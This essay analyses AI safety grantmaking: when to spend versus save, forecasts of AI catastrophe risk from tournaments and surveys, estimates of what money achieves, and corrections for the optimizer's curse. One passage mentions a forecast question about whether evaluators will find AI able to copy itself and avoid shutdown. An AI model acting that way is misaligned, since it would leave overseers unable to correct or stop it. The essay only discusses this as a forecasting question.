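Savings can also shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose roughly 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several big safety funders depend heavily on AI investments. One person he consulted relayed a 10% estimate from Claude and would have guessed higher. A crash would probably coincide with slow AI progress, so it would reduce savings in the late scenario, which is the one they are meant for in the two-date model. With p at 0.1 and savings worth nothing after an early arrival, a 10% chance that savings fall by 80% in the late scenario raises present spending from 30% to about 50%. Another respondent suggested that this might not matter much, because money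 would be worth less in that world anyway.

### Extra weight on early scenarios

If advanced AI arrives late, other people will have had time to notice the problem and fund work on it, but if it arrives soon, the only preparation will be what today's few funders have paid for. Under diminishing returns, a dollar spent preparing for early arrival therefore does more good, even if early arrival is unlikely.

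Suppose that in the two-date model savings are again worthless after an early arrival, and that other donors will add L times the funder's current budget if AI comes late. The best share of the budget to spend now rises from 3p to (3 + 2L)·p. With p at 0.1, the funder spends 30% now if other donors will add nothing, 50% if they will match its budget, and 90% if they will add three times its budget.

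New donors seem to be coming. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. Before the IPO, jefftk wrote in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors* that he should probably give more that year. He regretted not supporting 80,000 Hours more before Open Philanthropy began funding it. He also acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, or that its employees might want to fund other things. *We need unhobbled donors* predicts that the new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and argues that small donors should start the neglected projects that the largest funders won't.

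The usual reply is that little can be done before an early arrival. Research takes years, and a student who starts a PhD now won't finish in time. If this halves the value of any given amount of work in the early scenario, the formula for the best share still applies, but with a smaller p. A p of 0.3 becomes 0.15/(0.15 + 0.7) = 0.18, and spending falls from 90% to 53%. Doubling the weight on the early scenario instead raises p to 0.46, and the funder spends everything.

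MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, raise a different objection, about the stakes. They expect a future without an AI takeover to be better by default if advanced AI arrives late, because progress will probably be slower and give institutions more time to respond. If the late future is worth twice as much as the early one, the share of spending on early arrival again falls from 90% to 53%, even if the funder can reduce the risk equally well in both cases.

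Saving money isn't always enough to prepare for late arrival, though, because some work for long timelines has to start now, as MacAskill and Taylor point out. Work aimed at short timelines also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if advanced AI arrives late.

Hurrying may mean funding worse projects. In the comments on *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline*, one person argued that the gains from hurrying if advanced AI arrives early don't justify the expected losses if it arrives late. Another disagreed, citing funders, who often have to decide whether to fund a project that is quite good but not ideal. This commenter expected funders to be too cautious, because waiting for something better is the right habit in fields without a deadline.

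A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* used invented numbers to illustrate when to delay a donation. They valued $1 for their favourite project now the same as $1.70 for that project in a year. Because they might find a better project by then, they valued that $1.70 the same as $1.40 they could spend on anything. They would therefore wait a year only if their expected return were above 40%.

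## How well the main inputs are supported

Most of the models described so far depend on the probability that AI causes a catastrophe and on how much a given sum of money changes that probability. Nobody has measured either one. Researchers have collected many forecasts of the probability but have much less evidence about the effect of money.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them over four stages.

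The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecasters, so for questions about years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' answers. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 2100:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
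|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. The experts who stayed may have been unusually worried about AI.

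The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction from AI, with medians of 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. That isn't strong evidence for the lower numbers. The expert figure comes from five people, and superforecasters scored well mainly because they predicted one another's forecasts accurately, which might only mean that they had talked to one another a lot.

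The format of the institute's question may also have affected the experts' estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less affected by the format. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect would change the experts' answer enormously.

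Thirty-eight of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters on average gave a 9.7% probability to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk.

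Underestimating AI progress explains only part of the superforecasters' low estimates. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so a sixfold gap remained.

### Why the two sides disagreed

The institute then tried to find the source of the disagreement. In spring 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the worried experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose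 from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. They also didn't disagree much about the next few years. The best question they found that would matter to both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

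They disagreed more about how fast the world can change. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

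The two sides almost agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing. But a funder can't simply replace 0.12% with 30%, because the longer-term question covers more outcomes and a grant made today probably has little influence over a catastrophe in 2450.

### Newer surveys

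AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023, it asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for that survey.

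Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded to its latest survey. The survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions assumed the existential-risk point of view. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have made the results seem less credible than they are.

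The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, it asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Both figures are below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, though the two groups of experts are different. The experts in this panel also disagree a lot with one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

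Attitude surveys can't fill this gap, because someone could want to slow or stop AI development whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. For example, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey want to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

### What a tenfold disagreement does to a result

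The table shows what a $1 million grant would achieve under different forecasts if it removed 0.004% of the risk in each. It treats every forecast as the probability of extinction, even though the surveys defined the outcome differently.

| Probability of catastrophe | Microdooms removed | Cost per present life | Cost per life if the grant removes 0.0004% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics, 2023) | 0.048 | $2,600 | $26,000 |
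| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.15 | $820 | $8,200 |
| 3% (AI experts, 2022) | 1.2 | $104 | $1,040 |
| 10% (AI researchers, 2024) | 4.0 | $31 | $310 |
| 20% (worried experts, 2023) | 8.0 | $16 | $160 |

For a risk-neutral funder, a probability ten times as high makes the grant ten times as valuable. The grant's influence determines whether this changes the decision. If its influence is 0.004%, the grant is more cost-effective than GiveWell's malaria nets, which cost $4,100 per death averted, under every forecast in the table. It is less cost-effective than the nets under the two lowest forecasts if its influence is 0.0004%.

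This assumes that a grant removes the same fraction of the risk however high the risk is, which may not be true. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely because the technical problem is nearly impossible should also expect a grant to remove a smaller fraction.

The estimate also depends on how the funder combines the forecasts. A funder who thinks the sceptics and the worried group are equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average of 0.12% and 20%, which is about 10%. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining probabilities, is 1.5% and makes the grant look less than a sixth as cost-effective. Surveys usually report medians, but an expected-value calculation needs a mean. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the mean was almost twice the median.

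The definition of catastrophe can matter even more when a funder compares AI with biosecurity. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI was only 1.2 times as likely as pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (2.13% against 1.8%), but 32 times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.012%). A model that uses the wrong one of these ratios could overstate or understate AI's relative risk by a factor of more than 25.

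### Where estimates of marginal influence come from

Estimates of what money achieves differ much more than estimates of the risk. The table converts several from earlier sections to the same unit.

| Estimate | Microdooms per $1M | How the modeller obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, low case | 0.005 | Guessed the whole field's effect and divided it by researcher-years, here at $100,000 each |
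| Rethink Priorities' 2023 AI megaproject | 0.018 | Chose default inputs that users were meant to change |
| Existential risk researchers cited by Clatterbuck | 0.01 to 1 | Used the researchers' own figures for effective projects |
| Linch's comfortable price | 1 | Worked backwards from a project people were willing to fund |
| Safety research, middle case | 20 | Same method as the low case |
| Cook and Corlouer's spending model | 37 | Used Cook's own estimates, for a world where funders can affect the outcome |

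The highest figure is 7,400 times the lowest, whereas the probabilities in the previous table differ by a factor of 167. None of these figures is based on an observed change in risk. For its 2026 model, Rethink Priorities consulted experts it knew and settled on best guesses. It doesn't think the effective altruism community has good answers to many of these questions yet.

The 2022 tournament came closer to a structured estimate. Participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. The answers show where participants thought the next dollar would do the most good, but not how much good it would do.

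Conditional forecasts could help estimate the value of slowing AI progress. In the 2026 panel, the risk from AI by 2100 was eight percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Suppose a $100 million campaign made rapid progress one percentage point less likely and slow progress one point more likely. If the pace itself causes the extra risk, the campaign would remove 0.08 percentage points of risk, at $125,000 for each one-in-a-million reduction. The experts did say that rapid progress adds risk by leaving society less time to adapt. But the campaign's effect on the pace of AI is invented, and a campaign that slowed only the most careful developers could increase the risk.

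Conditional forecasts can mislead funders about what a grant would achieve when the event is only a sign of lower risk. For example, the worried experts said they would be less worried if METR found no dangerous abilities by 2030, but stopping METR's search for those abilities would not reduce the risk.

Case studies of policy face a similar difficulty. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. To estimate the marginal influence of a group that had campaigned for restrictions, an investigator would have to find out whether the government would have acted anyway and how much the suspension lowered the risk. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel thought companies' voluntary restraint was a substitute for government action. If they are right, a law that requires what companies would have done anyway removes very little risk.

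Case studies of training programmes have the same missing link, since alumni surveys can show at most that a course changed someone's career.

The evidence for backfire is also mostly testimony. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". If that's true, spreading concern about AI doesn't necessarily slow anyone down, and it may have given the race more competitors. However, six of the worried experts in the 2023 project lowered their risk estimates, and three said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention. Neither account includes a comparison with a world in which safety advocates did less, so Rethink Priorities' 30% chance of backfire in the 2023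 tool and Hazem's 10% are guesses.

### Why the largest estimate is probably too high

Suppose a funder assesses ten grants whose true cost-effectiveness is exactly at its funding bar, using estimates that are routinely wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. About half the time, the highest of the ten estimates will be more than 1,000 times the bar. The funder will think this grant is exceptional, although it is no better than the other nine.

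When a funder picks the grant with the highest of ten estimates, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the errors cancel out across all ten. This happens because a large upward error makes a grant more likely to rank first. The problem is called the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the funder compares more grants or the estimates get rougher.

The usual correction is the adjustment towards a prior belief that Karnofsky argued for. On a scale of powers of ten, where 0 is the bar and 3 is 1,000 times the bar, the formula is

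adjusted estimate = m + s²/(s² + e²) × (x − m).

Here x is the original estimate, e is the typical size of its error, m is the centre of the prior, and s is the prior's spread. For an estimate of 1,000 times the bar, x is 3. If the prior is centred on the bar with a spread of one order of magnitude, and the estimation error is two orders, the result is

0 + 1/(1 + 4) × 3 = 0.6,

and 10^0.6 is about 4. The grant that looked 1,000 times as good as the bar is probably about four times as good.

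The prior lowers the estimate for a better-measured grant much less. If a funder estimates that another grant is 10 times as good as the bar, with a typical error of only a factor of two, the same prior lowers that estimate to about 8. The funder should prefer this grant to the one estimated at 1,000 times the bar.

The adjusted estimate of 4 times the bar is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. The average is much higher, at about 33 times the bar, because the possible values span several orders of magnitude. But a prior with its median at the bar also implies that the average grant is 14 times as good as the bar, which few funders believe. If the funder instead chooses a prior whose average is at the bar, the adjusted average is 4 times the bar.

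### How to choose the prior

The correction replaces some of the guesswork about the grant with guesswork about the prior. The table shows adjustments to the same estimate of 1,000 times the bar, again assuming an error of two orders of magnitude in the estimate.

| Centre of the prior | Spread | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The bar | Half an order of magnitude | 1.5 times the bar |
| The bar | One order | 4 times |
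| The bar | Two orders | 32 times |
| The bar | Three orders | 120 times |
| A tenth of the bar | One order | 0.6 times |
| Ten times the bar | One order | 25 times |

People who think AI safety grants are much like other charitable projects will choose a narrow prior, since hardly any known charity is 1,000 times as good as a decent alternative. A wide prior makes more sense to those who think AI safety is unusual, because a small field working on a huge problem might contain a few extraordinary opportunities that a narrow prior would rule out in advance. Past results could help settle this kind of argument in global health, but nobody has a set of measured results for AI safety to estimate the spread from.

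The size of the error is also a matter of judgement. For the CURVE sequence, Rethink Priorities estimated how uncertainty grows as forecasts reach further ahead, and concluded that a funder using a prior may have to give less and less weight to long-term estimates. If the prior is centred on the bar with a spread of one order of magnitude, an estimate of 1,000 times the bar shrinks to 32 times the bar when the error is one order of magnitude, and to 2 times when the error is three.

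The formula also can't handle harm. It works in powers of ten, which are always positive, so it assumes the grant does some good. For the AI fund in Rethink Priorities' 2026 model, where modelled harm cancels almost all of the modelled benefit, the funder would need a prior on a linear scale, which includes negative numbers. A prior centred on zero would shrink the fund's score without changing its sign, while one centred slightly below zero could make the score negative.

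Rethink Priorities' upside-skeptical profile doesn't require choosing a prior, but it only reduces the weight of the best simulations for each fund. If all the simulations share an input that is ten times too optimistic, discounting the top 2.5% won't correct the error.

### Are explicit numbers worth having?

Rethink Priorities argues for building models even when the inputs are weak, because people who avoid numbers still make the same assumptions but don't notice them. "Unlikely to work" could mean a 1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and a project with a 1% chance is 1,000 times as good as one with a 0.001% chance.

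Publishing exact numbers also lets other people find mistakes, as when the Samotsvety member corrected Hazem's probability of catastrophe. But by then Hazem had already used the wrong figure to calculate a break-even donation, which shows the danger of getting a precise result from a wrong input.

The strongest objection is that a calculation makes a guess look like a finding. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it. A spreadsheet with 10% entered as an input doesn't show that caveat.

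Rethink Priorities accepts much of this. It says many allocations close to its published one are probably just as defensible, but that a fund has to decide where each dollar goes and can't do that with only a range. That justifies choosing one allocation, but it doesn't show that the model's choice is better than an even split or an experienced grantmaker's opinion.

Rethink Priorities also says that explicit models are harder to fudge, because the modeller has to follow the numbers and formulas once they are set. But a modeller who sees a strange result can still go back and change a moral weight, a risk profile or the credence in an aggregation method, and can usually find a respectable reason for doing so. Publishing the inputs before running the model would address this problem better than publishing them afterwards.

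Some critics of modelling in public policy say that models make political choices look technical and give their builders an appearance of neutrality and an advantage over everyone else. Rethink Priorities' model contains such choices, including how much a hen's suffering counts and how much to trust arguments about the far future. Donor Compass lets donors change these choices, but the people and animals who would benefit have no say in them. They also have no say in an experienced grantmaker's private judgement, which outsiders can't inspect.

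Intuition works worse in AI safety than in global health, because grantmakers get so little feedback. This weakens the argument, made by others, that AI safety is too hard to model and that funders should only model causes such as malaria. The choice between modelling and intuition depends on which loses less accuracy in AI safety, and nobody seems to have compared them on AI safety grants. The 2022 forecasts give a little reason for modesty about expert judgement, since individual forecasters did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change.

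Rethink Priorities understates how much a model must improve a fund's allocation to justify its cost. It argues that for a fund allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on modelling. But on $200 million, the budget assumed in its recommended split, a 0.001% improvement is worth $2,000, so a $1 million model would have to improve the allocation by 0.5%. That is still a low requirement if some causes do 10 or 100 times as much good as others and the model identifies the better ones more reliably than the judgement it replaces.
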